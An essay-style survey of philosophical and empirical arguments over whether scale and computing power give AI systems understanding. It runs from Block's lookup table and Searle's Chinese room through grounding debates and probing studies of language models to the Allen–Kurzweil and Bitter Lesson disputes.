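A third argument about quantity starts with a program that nobody would say can think. The program stores a reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say at each turn. The philosopher Ned Block used such a machine in 1981 to argue against the Turing test. It can pass any test of up to an hour by giving the replies that his imaginary Aunt Bertha would have given, but all the intelligence in it is hers.

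Loose versions of the lookup-table story cause confusion, and McDermott (2014), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, argues for some ground rules. The table has to be exhaustive, not a collection of tricks. Thinking beings must not have produced it by acting out replies to every possible input, because it would then be a recording of their understanding. Block's version comes close to requiring a table made that way.

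*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses a table of replies to every possible conversation to argue that no law of computation prevents a computer from passing the Turing test. Two people who talk long enough to judge each other conscious exchange a limited amount of information, which Aaronson generously puts at 10^20 bits. The number of possible conversations is therefore finite, and so is the table. Anyone who claims that computers will never pass the test has to argue that it would take too much time or memory.

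The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how much memory the table would take. English carries about one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to guess from those before them. That is about five bits a word, or 16.7 bits a second for speech at 200 words a minute. A conversation of n bits can go in 2^n ways, and the table needs an entry for each.

| Length of conversation | Information | Entries in the table |
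|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 167 bits | About 10^50 |
| 30 seconds | 500 bits | About 10^150 |
| 1 minute | 1,000 bits | About 10^301 |
| 5 minutes | 5,000 bits | About 10^1505 |

To find the largest possible table, Shieber (2007) estimated in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* how much information the universe can hold. He assumed one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics allows, about 10^−35 metres across. He got about 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. A table of that size could cover conversations of about 670 bits, or 140 words, which take less than a minute. If the estimate were too low by a thousand powers of ten, the limit would still be only about 800 words.

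Shieber (2014) refined the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*. A table as large as the universe would run out after 36.6 seconds, or after about 27 seconds if the time signals take to cross it is included. At a more realistic storage density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a machine one mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

Exponential growth in memory hardly helps, because each extra second of conversation multiplies the number of entries by about 100,000. If the world's memory grew 2.5-fold each year, as fast as sales of AI computing power, it would take more than twelve years to make room for one more second.

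A smaller machine might store only some of the conversations and pass if the judge stays within them. Shieber responds that if a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it handles at least 75 out of 100 chosen at random is less than e^(−100/16), or about 1 in 500. For at least 750 out of 1,000, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 10^27. But this argument works only if the conversations are chosen at random. Judges tend to ask predictable questions, so a machine with a good stock of prepared answers might do well against them.

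### What a compact program would have to contain

A program that can converse about anything and fits in the universe must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need nearly 10^20 entries, but the multiplication method that children learn at school fits on a page because it applies the same few steps to every pair. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a table reduces computing to a minimum if there is enough memory to store it. When there isn't, a program has to exploit regularities in its subject.

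Several of Searle's critics grant that a giant table would understand nothing, but they think the Chinese room seems convincing only because readers imagine something equally simple. They argue that explaining how a compact program could hold a conversation requires supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason, as one would expect of a mind.

Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but declines to endorse it. It would mean that two programs with exactly the same behaviour could differ in whether they were conscious because the resources needed by one grew exponentially with the length of the conversation (like 2^n) while those needed by the other grew much more slowly (like n^2). Shieber claims to have defeated Block's objection to the Turing test, but not to have shown that passing the test is enough for intelligence. Searle never said that his rule book was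 a table. His third premise also applies to a compact set of rules, because such rules still refer to symbols only by their shapes.

On this argument, a program has to generalise because its memory is limited. A machine with unlimited memory could pass the test without understanding anything, so the argument doesn't imply that more memory brings more understanding. Computing power matters because somebody has to find the compact program first. Aaronson mentions the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program for passing the test might exist but take exponentially large resources to find. Training a neural network is a search for such a program. If the search is easier than Kalai suggests it might be, more training compute could produce more competence, but otherwise no achievable growth in compute would be enough.

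The arguments bear very differently on competence and on content:

| Argument | Understanding as competence | Understanding as content |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Assumes that a program can have it in full | Computation alone can't produce it, if the third premise is true |
| Systems reply | No bearing | The man's ignorance does not settle whether the system understands |
| Luminous room | No direct bearing | Intuition can't establish the third premise, which may still be true |
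| Dennett on speed | A program must run fast enough for its surroundings | No bearing, unless content is nothing more than the right kind of control |
| Lookup table | A program that can converse about anything must generalise | Rules out one kind of program without content, but does not show that the others have it |

### The debate since large language models

Searle and his early critics argued about a program that nobody could write. Philosophers can now argue about real programs, large language models, but they still haven't reached a consensus. Some think that these models have passed the Turing test, and others deny it. Another view is that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people think the models are intelligent, because that belief determines how people act on the models' answers.

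Two works from 2025 show how far apart the sides are. In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems such as ChatGPT fully understand language and have beliefs and intentions. They start from what the systems do, such as answering questions, which they argue requires knowledge and therefore belief. They reject arguments that, like Searle's, start from the low-level workings of the program. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on being alive. His position is close to Searle's, though it concerns consciousness rather than meaning.

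If more computing power made language models more reliable, Cappelen and Dever would have more behaviour to cite in support of their position. Seth's argument would not change, because making a computer faster does not make it alive.

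## Can a system learn meaning from text, and does size help?

Searle's argument covers every program, however it was made. A narrower argument is that a program that learns only from text can't find out what the words refer to, because the coconuts and horses are not in the text. On this view, adding a camera or a robot arm could solve the problem. Researchers can also check the argument's predictions by looking inside trained networks.

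### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagines someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every word she looks up leads only to more characters. The task would be very hard if Chinese were her second language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it because they already speak a language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, because the dictionary never connects the characters to the things they stand for.

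He thought the second version described a program that only manipulates symbols. Its symbols mean something to its users, as the words in a book do to a reader, but nothing to the program. The program lacks grounding, the connection between a symbol and what it stands for. Neither using a larger dictionary nor reading the dictionary faster would supply that connection.

Unlike Searle, Harnad expected a solution. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, while Harnad's covers only symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules for combining symbols. Harnad's proposed solution even included neural networks. A system would first form sensory copies of what is in front of it, which would let it judge how alike two horses look. A neural network would then learn to detect the features that horses share and donkeys lack, and the name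 "horse" would attach to its output. The system could then combine the meanings it had learned into new ones. If it had learned to recognise horses and stripes, the description "horse with stripes" would let it recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

On this account, only a basic set of words needs direct contact with the world, and the rest get their grounding through definitions. But Harnad warned that engineers could not just finish a symbol system and then add a camera, because picking out the right objects is most of the work. His behavioural test for success was whether the system could tell apart, name and describe the things its symbols refer to. He conceded that a system could pass without having meaning in the subjective sense.

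Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, so it is debatable whether his problem applies to language models. Many teachers of the subject think it does, because a basic language model has only text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded, like any other string of symbols.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only to predict form, such as a language model, can't learn meaning. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between a form and the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker wants to get across, and understanding as recovering that intent from the form.

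In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. It learns to predict how B will answer almost anything A writes, and notices that certain words turn up in similar places in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

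The octopus handles small talk well, because such messages are mostly for company and need only be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions and asks how B's version turned out. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is and could not build the device. But it has seen B reply "Cool idea, great job!" to similar sentences containing "mango" and "nail", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, because listeners assume that a message has a point and work it out for themselves. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus fails, because helping would require knowing what sticks and bears are like.

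Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that a system could learn meaning if it had enough text, and they give two answers. The first is that quantity is irrelevant, because the octopus never observes what the words are about, however long it listens. The second is that people keep finding new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. The second answer is weak because it assumes that the octopus can only memorise, and Shieber's calculation showed that any program that holds long conversations on open topics has to generalise. The argument therefore depends on the first answer.

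In 2019 Bender and Koller typed the plea about the bear into GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give coherent advice. Bender and Koller could respond that people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, and that the models repeat it. They make a similar argument about systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. They admit that if such systems ever matched those trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it would instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender of their view can treat any success this way, but only by giving up the prediction that the octopus will fail a sensitive enough test and keeping just a claim about content.

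The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller exclude any model that learns from more than form, for example from photographs paired with text or from conversations marked as successful. They accept that even unit tests, short checks that state what a piece of code should output, would partially ground a model that could recognise them as tests. By that standard, post-training probably provides some grounding too, because developers reinforce code that runs and solutions that are correct. So the octopus is more like a language model after pretraining than a finished product of 2026.

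### Meaning as relations among concepts

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill think the octopus story assumes what it should prove. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they deny that reference determines meaning. "Justice" has no object that anyone can point to, and "aphid-sized accordion" makes sense although no such thing exists. A postage stamp need not be a small piece of paper, since a country could issue stamps made of glass, or stamps that exist only in a database. All of these have the same role: people pay for them so that the post office will deliver a letter. "Stamp" gets its meaning from its relations to "pay", "letter" and "deliver", and if one of those changes, so does the meaning of "stamp".

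Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. If it is right, text contains much of what a learner needs, because the people who wrote it have concepts that stand in these relations. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to inferring the law of gravity from the movements of the moon. In their view, the octopus knows something about coconuts but lacks other parts of the concept, such as what a coconut looks like. They treat reference as one optional part of meaning, so for them understanding comes in degrees.

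However, the relations between words don't by themselves determine what the words refer to. Suppose a learner knows that north is opposite south, that east is opposite west, and that a quarter turn leads from each direction to the next. All of this would still be true if the four directions were rotated together, so the learner could reason perfectly about routes and still not know which way to walk. One example, such as being shown which way is north, would be enough to settle all four. Text contains far more relations than these, and each one rules out some misreadings. So if conceptual role theory is right, a large text-only model should need only a few examples to connect its words to the world, and researchers can test that.

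*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another reply, from Mandelkern and Linzen, that doesn't rely on examples. People who never met the mathematician Peano can still refer to him because they belong to a community that has passed down his name. A language model trained on that community's writings may gain the ability to refer to things in the same way. Whether a program can belong to a community is disputed. In a 2022 survey, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

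### Moore's three views and the price of scale

Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, sorts these positions by how they define understanding. Searle, Bender and Koller treat it as a mapping between form and meaning, which a system either has or lacks. Kurzweil and Turing treat it as reliability, so a system that always responds sensibly understands, whatever happens inside it. Moore prefers a third view, that a system understands a message if it forms an internal representation similar to the one the speaker intended. A person who gives the right answer by luck is reliable for a moment but has not understood. Moore considers reliable behaviour necessary and the right representation sufficient, which is a reason to examine a model's internal representations as well as test its behaviour.

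Moore accepts that enough data and enough parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) could in theory produce a system that nobody can tell from a person in a written exchange. But he doubts that the cost is manageable, because exponential increases in size had brought only linear gains in test scores. He extrapolated from the results of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, and found that perfect scores on a range of English tests would take about 2.59 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim had put PaLM's cost at $10 million, so a run a hundred times as expensive would cost $1 billion. Such figures seemed infeasible to Moore.

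He was wrong about that. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 used about twice as much computation only three years later. His other objection has held up better. The tests he extrapolated did not cover knowledge that people get from moving, seeing and dealing with one another, and each additional kind of data requires more computation. He also notes that an American child has heard 10 to 50 million words by age five, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from about 300 billion words or pieces of words. That is 6,000 to 30,000 times as many. Because the child also learns by seeing and touching, Moore doesn't conclude from this difference that the model must be learning the wrong thing.

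### A board that nobody showed the network

Natural language is too complicated for anyone to list exactly what a model should represent. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) therefore used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses. The researchers wrote each game as a list of squares and trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists with a legal move. The training data contained no rules, no picture of a board, and no statement that square C4 is next to B4.

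After the network trained on 20 million random games, its first choice of move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

The researchers used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether each square is black, white or empty from the numbers passing through one layer of the network. The best probe got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained copy of the network. Most of the information therefore came from what the network had learned.

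A network might contain information that it never uses, so Li and colleagues also tested whether changing the information affected the network's output. They adjusted the numbers inside the network until the probe's output showed one disc in a different colour, and then checked which moves the network predicted to be legal. Its list contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The method worked equally well for positions that can't arise in a real game, where the network could not have been recalling an example.

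The probes needed some complexity of their own to read the board, so they might have been computing part of it themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed that doubt. They trained the probe to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. With those labels, the simplest kind of probe, which only takes weighted sums, classified 99.6% of the squares correctly. The researchers could also change the network's moves by adding a single set of numbers to each layer.

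They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often settled on its legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read. It may use shortcuts once few empty squares remain. The network therefore seems to combine a model of the board with simpler rules of thumb.

These experiments used one network with roughly 25 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth as many as GPT-3. They show that even a small network can form a map of whatever generated the sequences it learns to predict. They did not test whether larger networks form better maps, and the map does not connect the network to a physical board. Piantadosi and Hill would count the map as a good part of meaning, while Bender and Koller would consider it only a reflection of meaning.

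Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on 20,000 Othello games, each in a small, a medium and a large version. Illegal moves became rarer as the models grew. With more data, GPT-2's error rate fell from 49% with 2,000 random games to 10% with 2 million, and to less than 0.1% with the full set. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse. Models trained on the full set of championship games still had error rates of 22% to 37% when they had to produce two moves in a row. These figures measure play, so they show that size improved competence at a fixed task, but not whether it improved the models' internal representation of the board.

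Yuan and Søgaard also found that a simple transformation could turn one model's internal representations into another's, with up to 99% agreement. They present this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. The result is good evidence that different networks arrive at the same structure, but both models learned from lists of moves, so the transformation still links form to form.

### Who does the interpreting, the model or the probe?

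Bender and Koller's second test case was a language model trained on all the Java code on the internet, but never shown what the programs do, and then asked to run one. They thought the request absurd because the code alone doesn't show what the commands mean. Jin and Rinard (2023) tried a smaller version in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, using programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program in the training data followed a few examples of the grid before and after the robot's journey, and they trained the model only to predict the next piece of text.

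A probe was then used to read from the model the program's state partway through its run, which the training text never included. The probe became more accurate as the model's training went on. But the model might store only the list of commands so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from that list.

To control for this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the trained model but gave the commands new meanings, as if "turn left" now meant "move forward", and trained a new probe to read the positions that would result. If the probe were working out the positions itself from the list of commands, it should do about as well as before, because the list is just as complete under the new meanings. The new probe did clearly worse, so the model itself must have represented the outcomes under the original meanings.

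This doesn't quite refute Bender and Koller, because the before-and-after grids in the data are the kind of partial grounding they had allowed for. But the model also inferred the states in between, which were not in the data. The experiment varied the amount of training, and therefore the computing power used to train one model, but did not compare models of different sizes.

### Directions, colours and pictures

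The most direct test of whether size helps concerns the gap that relations leave open. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave text-only models a few examples that paired a word such as "north" with a position in a small grid world. They then tested the models on worlds of a different size or shape, and on words missing from the examples. For instance, a model that had seen north and east had to identify south and west. They ran similar tests with colours.

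GPT-2 models with about 100 million parameters did badly at both tasks. GPT-3, with 175 billion, could do both. Conceptual role theory predicts this result for a model that already has the right relations and lacks only a few fixed points. The result is also evidence that size matters, but GPT-3 had learned from far more text than GPT-2, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from size. Patel and Pavlick also found that the small models often failed to recognise what kind of answer the task required, so they may have had some of the structure without being able to use it. The grids were written as text, so even GPT-3 had linked a word to a place in a diagram and not to a direction in a street.

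Evidence about colours also comes from inside the models. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how language models arrange colour words with how people perceive colours. Piantadosi and Hill cite the result as showing that a model trained on text can recover the main geometry of colour space, in which orange, for example, lies between red and yellow.

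In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues extended the comparison from colours to pictures in general. They gave photographs to vision models and the photographs' captions to language models, then checked whether the two kinds of model represented the same items as similar. Agreement rose as the language models, which had learned from text alone, became larger and better at predicting text. Huh and colleagues suggest that models become alike because they are all modelling the same world. The rise with size supports the optimists more than the level of agreement, which reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

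### Good predictions without the law behind them

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report the clearest case of a network that predicts well without having learned the right structure. They trained it on simulated planetary orbits until it could forecast a planet's path very accurately. Newton's law explains these paths by a force that depends on the masses of the planet and its star and weakens with the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network a little further to output that force, then searched for a simple formula that matched its answers. The formula they found made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

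The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but did not carry over to forces. Kepler also described orbits correctly without knowing the law of force, so this failure is not unique to machines. It still matters if understanding means competence, because competence includes handling new situations. It also qualifies the Othello results. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on the game tended to treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network trained to predict moves may keep only the information about the board that it needs for its predictions.

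Suresh and colleagues reported a different weakness in 2023, discussed in a LessWrong post on conceptual coherence in humans and language models. They used several tasks to work out how people and language models organise familiar things, such as tools and reptiles. The models' arrangement was fairly close to the human one on any single task, but it was much less consistent across tasks than people's was. If a probe or test shows human-like structure in a model, that structure may therefore hold only for that task.

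| Study | What the researchers varied | Result for size or computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues | Neither; one small network | None; structure exists |
| Yuan and Søgaard | Model size and number of games | Larger models made fewer illegal moves |
| Jin and Rinard | Amount of training | More training gave more accurate internal states |
| Patel and Pavlick | Model size, together with training data | Only the largest model generalised |
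| Huh and colleagues | Model size and quality | Larger language models were more like vision models |
| Vafa and colleagues, on orbits | Neither; one network | None; the expected structure was missing |

All the studies that varied size or training found that more was better, but they cover narrow tasks. The orbit experiment leaves open whether a larger network would have found Newton's law. Training on more orbits would not necessarily have led the network to the law, since it already predicted orbits almost perfectly without it.

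### What images and action add

For words about visible things, pictures supply much of what the octopus lacks. A model trained on labelled photographs can pick out a coconut, and Bender and Koller agree that such data lets a system learn some of the meaning. Photographs also correct a bias in text. People rarely mention that a dog has four legs, so the words near "dog" are a poor guide to what dogs are like. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on both images and text match human judgements about words better than models trained on text alone.

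Still pictures also have limits. Moore gives the example of a tower of wooden blocks with a finger pointing at one of them, and asks whether you could remove that block without the tower falling. Someone who has played with blocks usually knows, but captions seldom include that information. *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023) cites a comparison in which models were better at learning what can be done with objects from three-dimensional and interactive data than from flat images. That is a single result, and it concerns the type of data, not the amount of computation.

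Studies of children also suggest that contact with the world is not enough by itself for learning language. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which English-learning infants picked up the sounds of Mandarin from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learned a new word when an adult was attending to the same object, but not when the voice came from behind a screen. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) builds this into its definition of grounding, in which an agent grounds a symbol by experiencing situations where the symbol is useful for the agent's own goals. The agent also needs a causal connection to its surroundings that doesn't pass through an observer.

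A chatbot that learns from photographs does not meet that definition, but a robot that learns by trying things might. Searle would have accepted neither. In 1980 he responded to the suggestion of adding cameras and arms by saying that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, some from a camera, and would still not know what any of them meant. For people who accept a less strict standard than Searle's, the practical problem is that interaction is slow. A company can collect billions of words in a day, but a robot learning how cups fall has to wait for each one to drop. Computing power can shorten the wait if the robot practises in a simulation, but the robot can then learn only what the programmers built into the simulation about cups.

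## Is AI short of ideas or short of computing power?

Programmers who simulate a falling cup must already know how cups fall, so the simulation can only be as good as their ideas. Some sceptics think the same is true of AI in general. They see competence as a conceptual problem and expect faster machines to achieve little until somebody works out what to run on them. Unlike Searle's argument, this one leads to predictions, and several are now old enough to check.

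### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. The title refers to Kurzweil's "singularity", a time around 2045 when machines would become so much more intelligent than people that nobody can foresee what would follow. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces their core argument that running existing software faster would not produce such machines. Programmers would have to write far more capable software, and for that they would first need a scientific understanding of human cognition. Faster chips would not speed up that science, and researchers were "just scraping the surface" of it.

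Allen and Greaves expected the science to slow as it advanced, an effect they called the complexity brake. The more deeply researchers study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, so a scientist who understands one circuit may have learned little about the next. Kling suspects in *The Complexity Brake* that research on cancer and on whole economies slows in the same way.

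Better brain scans would not be enough to simulate a brain. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes a comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone because the diagram leaves out how the parts work together. Biologists have a similar problem with the roundworm *C. elegans*. They have extensive data about its brain but still can't explain how the brain produces the worm's behaviour (Mitchell, 2020, *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*).

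The brake is a generalisation from experience, though, and science doesn't always get more complicated. One of Kling's readers pointed out that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. *Existential risk from AI* quotes Allen and Greaves as writing that important conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". That is as good a reason to distrust their own statement that the singularity would be "a very long time coming" as it is to distrust Kurzweil's date, since an unpredictable breakthrough may also come early.

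### Kurzweil's reply

Critics objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that they had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He answered that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from individually unpredictable events. For example, each molecule in a gas moves at random, yet physicists can predict the pressure very precisely. The comparison is weak because a gas contains so many molecules that their differences cancel out, whereas important ideas in AI are few and depend on one another. Bloom and colleagues also found that chip research needed ever more effort to sustain its pace of improvement, while a gas follows its laws without any such effort.

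He had a better argument about how much design the brain contains. If every circuit were unique, he wrote, describing the brain would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the brain can't contain more design than the genome, and he put the relevant part of the genome at only tens of millions of bytes. That is a few bits for every million of the brain's 100 trillion connections. The brain must therefore build most of itself by repeating patterns and gain the rest of its complexity through learning, which AI systems can also do.

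A short recipe can still be hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this one. But a short recipe does weaken the complexity brake, because researchers would have to understand only the recipe and not everything that results from it. Neural networks turned out to be like that. A program that defines and trains a language model can be a few hundred lines long, and people can use the model even though nobody fully understands the billions of weights that training produces.

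### Software without a science of cognition

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) divides the routes to human-level software into understanding the brain scientifically, copying a brain, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves' main argument against building from scratch was that AI research seemed far from its goal and was not accelerating. AI Impacts objected that this could not support a date, because predicting whether research will reach its goal by 2045 requires knowing both how fast it is progressing and how far it has to go, and Allen and Greaves had measured neither.

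Companies went on to build AI systems from scratch. In 2012, a year after the article, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of its design dated from the 1980s and 1990s. Earlier researchers had lacked both a collection of more than a million labelled photographs and graphics processors fast enough to train a large network on them. Large language models came later, and their developers had no science of cognition to work from either.

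So the premise that capable software needs such a science first was wrong, at least for much of what people in 2011 would have called intelligent behaviour. Within days, Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, had correctly objected that engineers can model systems they do not understand. However, he was thinking of scanning technology, which is not how engineers have produced such behaviour so far.

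Ridley recounts that Allen had also criticised Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, because its knowledge was brittle and confined to one domain. Today's leading language models are not confined to one domain, but whether their knowledge is brittle is still an open question. Their prediction that the singularity will not come by 2045 cannot be confirmed for almost another two decades.

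### Mitchell's barrier of meaning

Melanie Mitchell objects that machines can classify or translate without grasping the concepts involved, and therefore fail when a situation differs even slightly from their training. People, by contrast, understand the situations they meet. She calls this gap the "barrier of meaning", a phrase from the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash through it. Her objection does not depend on how fast brain science advances.

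In 2018 she co-organised a workshop where thirty researchers from AI, psychology, biology and philosophy discussed what the machines lacked. Instead of proposing a definition of understanding, they listed things that go along with it in people and animals:

- Core knowledge, which infants have at birth or soon after: objects persist and push one another, and other people have aims.
- Abstraction and analogy, which let someone carry a concept into a new situation after a few examples.
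- Models of cause and effect, including a model of one's own thinking that shows when one needs more information.
- Active learning, in which the learner chooses what to look at next.
- A body, although the participants disagreed about how much this matters.

Under one proposed test, a machine that understands "jump" should be able to jump when told to, point to someone else who is jumping, and act out a jump with two fingers. It should also avoid hitting the ceiling, and jump gently when people are standing nearby. None of these behaviours is hard to program on its own, but it is hard to get them all from one concept, including those the programmer didn't anticipate, such as avoiding the ceiling.

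Mitchell did not rule out that bigger computers would help. She reported that researchers were still debating whether more data or more network layers would be enough, or whether something more fundamental was missing. She also complained that researchers trained most of their systems on one narrow task with one restricted set of data and discarded them after the experiment, so the systems had no need to form concepts that they could use elsewhere. That was a fair description in 2018, but it fits large language models badly, since developers train them on text about almost every subject and people use them for a very wide range of tasks. Her complaint about passive learning still applies to pretraining, when a model does not choose what it reads next, though an AI agent can look things up and run experiments after training.

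In The New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2018), Mitchell wrote that she was "certain" the latest predictions of human-level AI would fall short. Mind Matters' *Machines just don't do meaning* (2018) quotes the two predictions she had in mind. Mark Zuckerberg had said Facebook would aim to beat people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years, and Shane Legg of Google's DeepMind had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s.

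Legg's date, the mid-2020s, has come without agreement that machines match people across the board, so on most readings Mitchell was right to doubt his forecast. Zuckerberg's ten-year forecast, counted from her article, runs to 2028. But being right about Legg's date doesn't confirm Mitchell's reason for doubting it. Machines could have fallen short because they lacked a kind of understanding that scale can't supply, or because they were a few years short of the necessary computing power. Test scores will not easily decide between these explanations because, as Mitchell warned, benchmarks tend to contain regularities that let a program do well by "cheap tricks".

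### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years, general methods that make use of computation had been the most effective by a large margin. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. The available computing power hardly changes during a research project of a few years, so the quickest way to get results is to build in what people know about the problem. But if a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, as it has with AI chips, it buys about seven times as much after five years. By then, a simpler method that can use all that computation has usually overtaken the one built on human knowledge.

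Sutton's best-known case is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and according to Sutton they were dismayed when massive search and special hardware beat Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

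Sutton also wrote that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that researchers should therefore stop building in simple theories of space, objects or other agents and build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things. He would refuse to program in half of the items on Mitchell's list. He agreed with Allen and Greaves that the mind is enormously complicated, but they concluded from this that progress would be slow.

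Critics replied that the winning methods were ideas too, a point the roboticist Rodney Brooks made within days in his essay "A Better Lesson". Vision networks work well partly because their designers thought to build in the assumption that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on Sutton's essay, describes Sutton's alternative as identifying a structure that scales to enormous quantities of computation, and identifying one is itself conceptual work.

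Chess shows how much an idea can contribute. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks eight moves ahead, counting both sides, has to examine 35^8 positions, or about 2.3 trillion. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million a second, that takes more than three hours. A method called alpha-beta pruning lets a program abandon a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than another it has already checked. If the program looks at the best moves first, it reaches the same answer by examining only about 2 × 35^4 positions, or three million, which takes about a hundredth of a second. Computer scientists had worked out this method by the early 1960s. At greater depths, the growth in computing power between then and 1997 would not have made up for its absence.

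Deep Blue also used a library of openings and scoring rules that its programmers refined with the help of grandmasters. Sutton chose his cases after the results were known, and they include no general methods that used a great deal of computation and failed. These objections leave a narrower version of his claim standing, which is that when computing power is growing fast, ideas that can use it beat ideas that can't.

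### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many people who work on language models cite "The Bitter Lesson" in support of their approach, but Sutton himself does not. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued that language models imitate what people say instead of learning the consequences of actions. He said they have no goal in the world that would show whether a prediction was right, and they don't keep learning while they work. He granted that they use enormous amounts of computation, but said they also depend on a vast amount of human knowledge in the form of text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, just as self-taught programs overtook hand-built ones in Go.

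Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds "world models". According to the French magazine Alliancy, he still held in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He objects to what they predict. A program that predicts the next frame of a video has to guess details nobody could know, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun wants a system to predict only an abstract description of what will happen, and to plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

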